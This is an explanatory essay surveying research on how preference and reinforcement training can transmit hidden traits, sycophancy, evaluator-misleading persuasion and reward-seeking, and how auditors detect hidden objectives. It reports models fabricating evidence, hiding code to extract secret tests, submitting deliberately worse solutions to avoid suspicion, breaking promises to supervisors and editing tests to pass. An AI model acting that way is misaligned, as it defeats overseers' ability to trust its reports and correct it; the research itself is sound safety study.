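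- **Emission.** The animal has to affect the judge's scores. It did so in 45 of the 46 settings. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal came with a slight leaning toward larger or smaller numbers.
- **Absorption.** The judge has to favor lists that move this particular student toward the animal. Making a list more probable changes parameters that the student also uses to name animals, and the side effect can go either way.
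- **Transfer.** These small pushes have to add up over 80 steps of training, while the student's own lists keep changing. In some settings the direction of the push reversed partway through.
- **Behavior.** The change has to reach the words the student would actually say. In one setting, the student's preference shifted but the probability of the capitalized name that starts a direct answer did not.

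Much of the signal that passes through these stages seems to come from naming the animal in the judge's instruction, and may not reflect a liking for it. When Kim and Choi changed the instruction from "You love" to "You hate", the judge mostly kept its leaning toward larger or smaller numbers. Judges told to hate the animal still produced transfer in three of six settings, compared with five of six for judges told to love it.

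The researchers also tried traits that would worry a developer more, using judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. At the end of training, six of the twelve settings showed a reliable shift, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's trait. The choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point.

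### Judges from another model family

Kim and Choi then replaced each judge with a model from a different family than the student's, so Qwen models judged Llama students and Llama models judged Qwen students. These judges' scores still reflected their animals in 45 of 46 settings, but no setting showed detectable transfer. Larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, also produced no detectable transfer in the 16 combinations tested, even when they came from the student's own family.

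The transfer failed at the absorption stage. A Llama and a Qwen that both prefer elephants favor different lists. Across a set of lists, the elephant preference's effect on the new judge's scores correlated at most 0.12 with its effect on the scores of the student's own judge. The new judge rewarded lists that did little to move this student toward elephants. A very small effect could still exist, since the experiments could only detect effects above a certain size. But when the researchers pooled all 46 settings, the effect was clearly larger with a judge built from the student's own model.

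### Traits hidden in ordinary preference data

Preference data made of ordinary text can carry a hidden trait between model families. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start with an existing preference dataset and a trait, such as answering in Spanish. They instruct a model to show the trait and measure how much the instruction raises the probability of each answer. Each pair's score is the rise for the preferred answer minus the rise for the rejected one. They keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student model on them with DPO. The student answers in Spanish, even though the original data contains no Spanish and they didn't change any text or labels.

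Their explanation treats a model's log probabilities as approximately

log P(answer | instruction, prompt) ≈ ψ(prompt, answer) · φ(instruction),

where ψ and φ are long lists of numbers and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Almost every answer then has some slight correlation with almost every trait. Suppose each pair pushes a student 0.01 units toward Spanish or away from it. In 10,000 pairs picked at random, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 unit in one direction or the other. If someone picks 10,000 pairs that all push toward Spanish, the total is 100.

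Feng and colleagues repeated this with pairs from SHP, a dataset based on votes by Reddit users. A larger β, which increases the penalty for drifting from the starting model, strengthened the hidden trait, and a small enough β eliminated it. In the bullet-point example, by contrast, a larger β limited the habit. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restrained model has to fit the data in a simple way, and that adopting one broad trait may be simpler than learning thousands of separate details. In their experiments on number lists, more distinct examples also strengthened the hidden traits.

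Someone selected these datasets to carry a trait, but Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found something similar in data that developers had built for ordinary use. In about half of the preference data for the open model OLMo 3, an answer from the large model Qwen3-32B is always preferred to one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

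Training on only the half of the data that follows the rule gave 35%, and training on the same half with the labels swapped gave 0.6%. Yet a reader of the text would expect the opposite. A language model checked all the pairs and found that winning answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than losing answers did (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one of the two answers accepted a user's false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time.

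Blank and colleagues argue that the student learned how the two Qwen models differ, including a difference that barely shows in their answers. The large Qwen model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Across 15 model pairings, the student tended to be more sycophantic when this ratio was higher (R² = 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit). Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so a high ratio often comes with a large gap in ability, and the correlation can't fully separate the two. The swapped labels do show that it matters which model's answers are labeled as preferred.

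### Putting a hidden trait into words

Such traits are hard to find by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build datasets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behavior in unrelated ways. Machine learning researchers who read samples from 64 datasets correctly predicted a resulting behavior in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86%. These datasets contain answers to imitate, not preference labels, but a developer who checks preference data by reading it faces the same difficulty.

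Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for an instruction that would affect a model much as training on the data would. They first find a string of numbers that, used in place of the model's instructions, makes the model fit the preference labels as well as possible. They then ask the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keep the sentences that fit the labels best.

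Hu and colleagues tested this on two sets of 25,000 pairs, one selected to make a model sycophantic and the other to make it malicious. They had selected both sets with Aden-Ali and colleagues' method. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction that revealed the trait. Random pairs from the same source gave bland instructions. The recovered instructions can include nonsense, such as one from the sycophancy data that combined a promise to give only compliments with the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues tested only data built to carry a trait, so it is unclear how well the method would find one that got in by accident.

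In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for hidden traits in the trained models instead of the data. They train copies of one model on several tasks written by the same teacher and look for a parameter change that is nearly the same in every copy. Exaggerating that change makes the model bring up the hidden trait even in answers about other things, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. They tested the method on text that a teacher wrote, not on a judge's choices.

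### Could human raters do the same?

A person who loves cats probably can't pass that on to a model by choosing between lists of numbers. Kim and Choi's judges failed to pass on a trait when they came from a different model family than the student, and a human rater has even less in common with the student. The successful judges' scores also came from the probabilities they assigned to each list, not from stated opinions. When Magistrali and colleagues tried a judge that compared two lists and picked one, as a person would, the results were weak and inconsistent.

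Raters might still pass on an unrelated trait through associations that many models share. Suppose people who hold a certain political view also tend to like formal prose, and that formal prose often goes with that view in the text models learn from. If these people consistently choose the more formal of two recipes, a model trained on their choices could move slightly toward their politics. Aden-Ali and colleagues' results make this plausible, because the hidden traits in their experiments transferred from one model family to another. But researchers who run such experiments keep only the pairs that push a model toward the trait they want. Hu and colleagues used about 3% of the pairs available to them. A developer normally trains on all of a rater's choices, and most of their slight effects on the model could cancel out.

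People could more easily pass on a trait that belongs to the model whose answers they prefer. If raters usually choose answers from a stronger model, and that model also gives in more easily when a user objects, their labels would resemble the rule behind the OLMo 3 data. This could happen even if the raters disliked sycophancy and never rewarded an example of it. The risk is probably smaller when the answers come from many models. In the other large part of the OLMo 3 data, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from 23 models, and training on that part alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset did.

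There is very little direct evidence about human raters. In one small, informal pilot, experimenters trained four copies of a very small model on non-political PRISM conversations, each with about 600 pairs from raters in a different country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). The American copy used slightly more colons and the British copy slightly more question marks, but a classifier could tell their answers apart only 53% of the time. On survey questions about topics like religion and the environment, no copy reliably matched its own country's opinions better than the others did. With so few pairs, the pilot could easily have missed a weak effect. The raters had also written their own prompts, so even the difference in punctuation may not have come from their choices.

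Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models partly memorize the choices of certain groups, but this doesn't settle the question either, because they tested predictions of those choices, not opinions on other subjects. A direct test would have two groups with opposing views choose between the same pairs of answers, on subjects unrelated to those views. The experimenters would train one model on each group's choices and others with the labels swapped, then ask all of them about the views on which the groups disagree.

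## When does a model learn the rater instead of the task?

A policy that adds bullet points to every answer learned that habit from its raters' judgments, but the policy may contain no information about the raters themselves. Other models also adjust to the person they are talking to, or predict what will score well.

Suppose a user asks whether a mediocre essay is good, and the model calls it excellent. The model may praise every essay because raters tended to choose answers with praise. It may instead have learned to respond to a cue, such as the user saying they wrote the essay. Or it may represent its grader, meaning whatever scores its answers, and praise the essay because it expects praise to score well. All three explanations fit this answer, but they predict different behavior when conditions change.

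| Why the model praises the essay | If the user says a rival wrote it | If the model comes to believe its grader rewards harsh reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded habit | Still praises it | Still praises it |
| Adapting to the user | Criticizes it | Still praises it |
| Reasoning about the grader | Does whatever it thinks the grader wants here | Criticizes it |

Only the last of these is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. A model may also rely on habits in ordinary chat but reason about graders when it writes code, so the paper treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task.

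### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how training could produce a model of the rater even when the developer only wants good answers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what is happening in the vault and predicts what the camera will show. The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on the answers people give after watching the video.

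This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

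Let T(x) be the true answer in situation x, and H(x) the answer a person would give. The direct translator reports T(x), and the human simulator reports H(x). Every training label is H(x), so the human simulator always matches the labels, while the direct translator matches them only where T(x) = H(x). If people label 10,000 situations and get 50 wrong, the direct translator loses 50 points and the human simulator loses none. If they make no mistakes, both reporters score perfectly, so even flawless labeling gives no reason to prefer the direct translator.

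In preference training, the labels record what the rater would choose. Suppose a model is giving feedback on an essay that contains a wrong date, and the rater won't notice the error. A policy that predicts the rater's opinion can leave the date alone, while an honest policy points it out and may lose to a more flattering answer. On essays where the rater would catch every mistake, nobody could tell the two policies apart by their scores.

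The two outcomes can score equally without being equally likely. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would learn to translate, since the predictor has already done most of the computation. They want a training method that never fails, so they reject a method if they can describe one consistent way it could fail. Their argument shows that the problem is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

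Developers could try adding a training signal that favors learning the task over learning the rater. One proposal in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator uses little of that state. But a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would find possible. Its answers would then vary more without being more honest.

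A human simulator isn't necessarily a reward-seeker. It represents what a person would believe, but it may have no representation of being scored.

### Habits that accompany a high score

The best evidence that human raters' habits spread through training is the increase in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues measured. That result is not evidence that the policy learned anything about raters as people.

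A trait can spread even if no grader favors it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Only an action's hidden quality affects its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also have a trait that is more common among higher-quality actions, and this trait becomes more common during training even though it has no effect on the reward.

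A habit in a trained model is weak evidence that raters liked it, because the habit may just be more common in good responses. Suppose that 8 of 16 possible actions are good, and that a trait appears in 6 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. A policy that chooses at random shows the trait half the time. Once it learns to choose only good actions, with equal probability, it shows the trait 75% of the time. Similarly, if careful essay reviews open with a compliment more often than careless ones do, a developer who rewards care could end up with more compliments too.

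Training with automatic graders can also give a model habits that don't show up in its usual scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as overstating how likely they were to be right or copying text to raise an automatic score. In some cases, ordinary performance held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled a test. This takes more than a fixed habit because the model has to recognize the situation, but it doesn't have to reason about what a grader rewards.

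### Agreeing with the person who is asking

Sycophancy can be a fixed habit, such as praising everyone. But a model that agrees with people who hold opposite views has to pick up each person's view from the conversation.

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), looked for the source of sycophancy in the helpfulness labels of HH-RLHF. It fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people chose from a set of the answers' features. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features when the others were held constant. The labels also favored truthful answers, so when a user is wrong, they reward both agreeing with the user and giving the correct answer.

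Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear a caveat. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to judge whether each user's claim is valid, then to score each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the claim). The paper applies this method to human choices in three datasets.

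| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and say it undermines the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. As with bullet points, though, training could turn a weak preference into a strong habit. When the two answers in HH-RLHF or LMArena differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. If agreement itself caused those wins, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers to a prompt that agree with the user from 30% to about 94%. With the Community Alignment figures, the share would reach only 54%. These calculations unrealistically treat all agreeable answers as equally good.

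Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and LMArena. The datasets differed more when users were wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in LMArena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters partly explain these differences. Another possible reason is that the two answers in LMArena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

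Raters also favored agreement more when the user seemed unwilling to hear a different view. Training on such labels rewards a policy for agreeing more with users who sound closed-minded, even though they most need correcting.

The clearest evidence that models adapt comes from changing the information they have about the user while keeping the question the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models this way, using 3,298 questions written to invite agreement from particular fictional users. Putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A previous conversation with a different fictional user also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Personal conversation of any kind therefore seems to have made the models more agreeable, beyond any tailoring to a particular identity.

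A language model scored these answers too, although its scores agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test sample. The comparison shows how models respond to a profile but not how they came to do so. Blank and colleagues did find that sycophancy in OLMo 3 rose during preference training, but the training labels were based on which AI model had written an answer, not on human choices.

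An automatic grader's instructions can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose scoring criteria either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the criteria emphasized these values than when they suppressed them. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had picked these 20 values from 3,602 because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

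### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved feedback from users rather than hired raters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

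Unlike a hired rater, a user who gives a thumbs-up is often judging advice about their own life and usually has no second answer to compare it with. According to Shapira and colleagues' formal account, training on thumbs-ups would increase sycophancy if answers that agree with the user scored higher on average.

The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed to the flattery, but it didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. Its account is well informed because it comes from the people who ran the training, but we can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

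### Does training teach models to mislead evaluators?

Users may know they are being flattered. It is more worrying if training makes a model better at getting people to accept false answers, as the human simulator argument predicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for being right and weren't told whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

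None of these people supplied the reward during training. For the stories, it came from a reward model trained either on LMArena votes or on earlier human judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, it came from the two easiest tests in the benchmark, which Wen and colleagues chose because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Training raised the share of answers to story questions that people accepted by 9.4 percentage points with the LMArena reward model and 6.0 points with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments. In programming, the share of outputs accepted rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely rose. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the second reward model, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. In programming, the corresponding share rose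 by 18.3 points. The trained models made up or cherry-picked evidence from the stories, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

Other researchers later examined the code and found serious problems with the story experiments. The reward models never received the story, so they couldn't check answers against it. The policy received only the opening, and by GPT-4o's estimate, about 87% of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A policy trained this way can learn to sound right but not to be right more often. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

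They then corrected the experiment that used the LMArena reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment the reward had risen without any gain in accuracy.

The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. They didn't repeat the tests on people or correct the other two experiments. In about a third of the programming cases, the policy had received only part of the task description, which could have made its programs worse or more confusing.

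In response, Wen and colleagues said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and that many developers cut off long inputs. The first point reasonably describes hurried raters. But the paper presents its setup as standard training, and few developers would knowingly ask a model about a story it can't read.

The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models still holds, but the experiments don't show that ordinary preference training has this effect. They better support the narrower claim that training rewards persuasion when the grader can't check the answer. The corrected experiment also supports this claim, since accuracy improved once the grader had the story and could check answers against it.

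The results also don't show that the models represented their evaluators. Making up a quotation could be a habit that happened to score well. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect bad behavior. It had almost perfectly detected behavior deliberately planted in another model, but it did no better than chance here. That is consistent with a model that had no plan to deceive anyone, though the method may not work on a different kind of model.

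### Models that reason about their graders

The evidence that models represent their graders is more recent, and nearly all of it comes from tasks with automatic grading. Much of it appears in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Højmark and colleagues review several system cards from 2026.

Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their written reasoning about what a grader would probably check, then tailored their output to it. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look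 suspicious if anyone checks".

Such reasoning doesn't always explain what a model does. A model may write about its grader and then act for some other reason, or act on a belief about the grader that it never writes down. The results for Claude Fable 5 are stronger because Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader and steered the model away from it. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it score well.

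METR, an outside organization that tests AI models before release, found related behavior in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This kind of cheating shows that a model is targeting the grading process, at least on that task, regardless of its stated reasoning.

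Højmark and colleagues give an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The ultimate goal of a model like this is hard to determine. It could pursue reward for its own sake or to avoid being changed by further training, and the two would look much the same while a grader was present. Some readers of o3's reasoning concluded that its only goal was its score on the current task, but one of the researchers who studied the model replies in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that "we can't tell what it is".

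Reward-seeking may also depend on the model. When Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their graders, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

Models may not reason about human raters the way they reason about graders in programming tasks. A programming task often comes with information about how it will be graded, such as a file of tests, but nothing in the prompt says that a rater likes compliments. A model could still use general knowledge of what raters like, but the system-card examples that Højmark and colleagues review don't show models doing this.

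### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Training a model on more varied tasks could favor a strategy that works on all of them, such as finding out what the grader rewards. This could happen even if the variety discourages tricks that work on one task but fail on another.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training steps. If all of them go to one task, a habit suited to that task gets up to 1,000 steps of practice. If the developer spreads them over 100 unrelated tasks, each specialized habit gets only 10. Reasoning about the grader could get practice from all 1,000 if what the model learns on one task carries over fully to the others. Even if only 1% carries over, reasoning about the grader gets the equivalent of about 20 steps on each task, twice as many as the specialized habit.

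*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model. On each task, the simulated model either reasons about reward or uses a method specific to the task, and whichever it uses more improves faster. Reasoning about reward wins once there are enough different tasks, if it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specialized methods. The less common it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to win.

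The toy model's result depends mostly on its assumptions that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. Readers of the post also objected that arithmetic carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so variety may favor harmless general skills. They added that reasoning about the grader takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the model still has to learn each task.

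Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. It predicts the direction of the pressure, not the size of its effect, so a model that rarely reasons about its grader at the start may move only slightly toward reward-seeking.

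The same logic might apply to human raters. When raters' tastes conflict, a policy does better if it can guess from the prompt which kind of rater will judge its response, as with the raters who typed in lower case. Training would then favor a policy that adapts to the user, and perhaps eventually one that forms a representation of the rater. The work on varied training concerns reinforcement learning in general, and we don't yet know whether a more varied group of raters has this effect.

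## How can one test whether a model is tracking its rater?

A model that tracks its grader behaves just like one that does the intended task whenever the grader rewards that task. A useful test therefore has to create a situation where the two models would behave differently, as Pfungst did when he kept the answer from everyone who questioned the horse.

With a language model, a tester can also change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research turned this into a measurement in July 2026.

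### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The test starts with two copies of one model. Each copy trains on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, office memos and training manuals. Half of them describe what the automatic grader of OpenAI's coding tasks rewards, and the other half describe what some other party wants. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

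gap = R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − R(other party wants f, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of programs with feature f, here comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with leadership would have a negative gap. A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so for most comparisons the researchers subtract the logarithms of the odds instead.

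The documents need a second party because changing only one party's preference caused a problem in an earlier version of the test. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership would want to obey the law and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that reads about a grader's taste may assume that users share it and follow it for their sake. If the documents give users the opposite taste, the model can't please both.

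Højmark and colleagues chose three coding style questions with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They made the style the grader wanted conflict with what users wanted, what leadership wanted, or what a fictional EU law required, with the law serving as a control. The training documents never show an AI model adopting a style, because a copy trained on them might simply imitate that model.

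### Why train the belief in?

Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would take much less work, but a model might not accept the beliefs there, because they are false and rather odd (OpenAI's leadership does not insist on double quotes). A capable model may also infer that it is being tested and do what it predicts the tester wants. In one hand-picked transcript, GPT-5.5 did this and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

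The researchers tried the easier version of the test anyway, on an early and a late version of o3. Both tended to side with the grader, but the late version did so no more than the early one, and on many comparisons it did so less. Without an added instruction to think about each party's preferences, the models often ignored them. GPT-5.5 clearly followed the grader when the conflict appeared in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when it appeared in the user's message.

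Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt version can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it. Their argument relies partly on the expectation that reward-seeking grows during training, which matches the document version's results but not the prompt version's. Without that expectation, the results show only that the two methods disagree. The effect of position is a better reason to distrust the prompt version. Another is that the late o3 followed instructions in prompts less reliably in general, which would shrink its gap regardless of how much it sought reward.

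### What the test found

The researchers applied the document version to four checkpoints of o3, which are copies OpenAI saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, grew between the first checkpoint and the last, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more willing to follow anyone the documents described.

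The gap between grader and users clearly grew on short Python exercises, but whether it grew on some other tasks is uncertain. It probably shrank on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

The researchers ran a second experiment on honesty because quotation marks are harmless. The model had to finish a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. One copy of the model had trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty. The other had trained on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

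| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

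The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they made it dishonest. But when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the model mostly kept its word, even though leadership in those documents wanted the task done. A developer who saw only the 9% could easily mistake that result for a settled habit of honesty.

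Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack by editing test files to pass coding tests. On short Python exercises, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b favored the grader's choice between comprehensions and loops by an average of 33 points, while the version trained to reward-hack favored it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less strongly. The documents mention none of the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

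### Could something else produce the gap?

To check whether the method identifies the right party, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python exercises, the test identified the right party for all three. On the other three kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader and the extra training did move it toward users. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the test can identify the wrong party when a model's leaning is weak.

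Chance differences between training runs seem small. When the researchers trained one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully separate runs would probably vary more.

Differences in memory are harder to rule out. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents in its written reasoning more often than the early one, and a model that remembers them better could show a larger gap even if it were no more inclined to satisfy graders. The gap still grew when the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference. But on ten of the 14 tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, and sometimes none, so the comparison relies on few cases.

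The same records raise another doubt, because nearly all of the models' remarks about the documents concerned the grader and hardly any mentioned what users, leadership or the EU wanted. The method depends on the model choosing between two parties. A model that recalls only that graders like single quotes isn't making that choice, and it may use them because they sound like good practice. Counting only responses with correct recall doesn't solve this, since a response passes even if the model recalls only the grader's preference. Arguably, thinking of the grader first is itself part of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues do show a transcript in which the late checkpoint recalls both parties' preferences, calls its plan "explicit deception", and goes ahead, but they chose that transcript by hand.

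The trend across checkpoints is safer evidence than the size of any one gap, because if the documents about graders happened to be more convincing than the others, they would inflate the gap at every checkpoint. However, the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the beliefs affected behavior. A zero may mean only that a model didn't absorb the beliefs, which could also explain the missing effect in Olmo 3. In a discussion of the work, one of the researchers also expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would be better at noticing that the claims don't fit with what else they know.

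### Finding a hidden objective without knowing what it is

Højmark and colleagues knew which belief to change, but someone auditing a finished model may not know what to look for. Anthropic studied this situation in 2025 with a game in which one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and four teams tried to discover it.

According to a reader's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the paper about the game, the model first read invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models. In these documents, reward models gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, for example, and gave health advice lower scores if it suggested seeing a doctor. The model then trained to exploit 47 of these quirks, first by imitating examples and then through reinforcement learning, which also penalized it for admitting its objective.

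The five remaining quirks made it possible to test whether the model had learned a collection of habits or a general tendency to do what reward models favor. The model had seen text saying that reward models favor these five quirks, and it exhibited them even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. It also picked up new quirks from its prompt, and did so more when the prompt attributed them to reward models than when it described similar preferences unrelated to reward models. Neither result would follow if the model had learned only 47 separate habits.

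The teams had to explain the model's odd behavior using different tools. Teams 1 and 2 had the model, its training data and a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, applied here to the model's internal activity. Team 3 had the model and the data but no autoencoder. Team 4 could only chat with the model. According to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, Teams 1, 2 and 3 identified the objective and Team 4 did not.

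Auditors used the autoencoder to link the odd behavior to internal features that also responded to the documents about reward models, which led them to those documents. Searching the training data by meaning could sometimes find the documents too. The model also revealed more when it wrote the user's side of a conversation than when it answered as an assistant.

Only one team had the lowest level of access, so skill or luck could have decided the outcome rather than access to the data. The teams couldn't play again once they knew the answer, but AI agents can, because each attempt starts afresh. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts on its own, and in 42% when a further process combined the findings of many agents. Internal tools and searching the training data were again key to winning. Anthropic had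 used this game to develop the agent, so the agent's success rate elsewhere may be lower.

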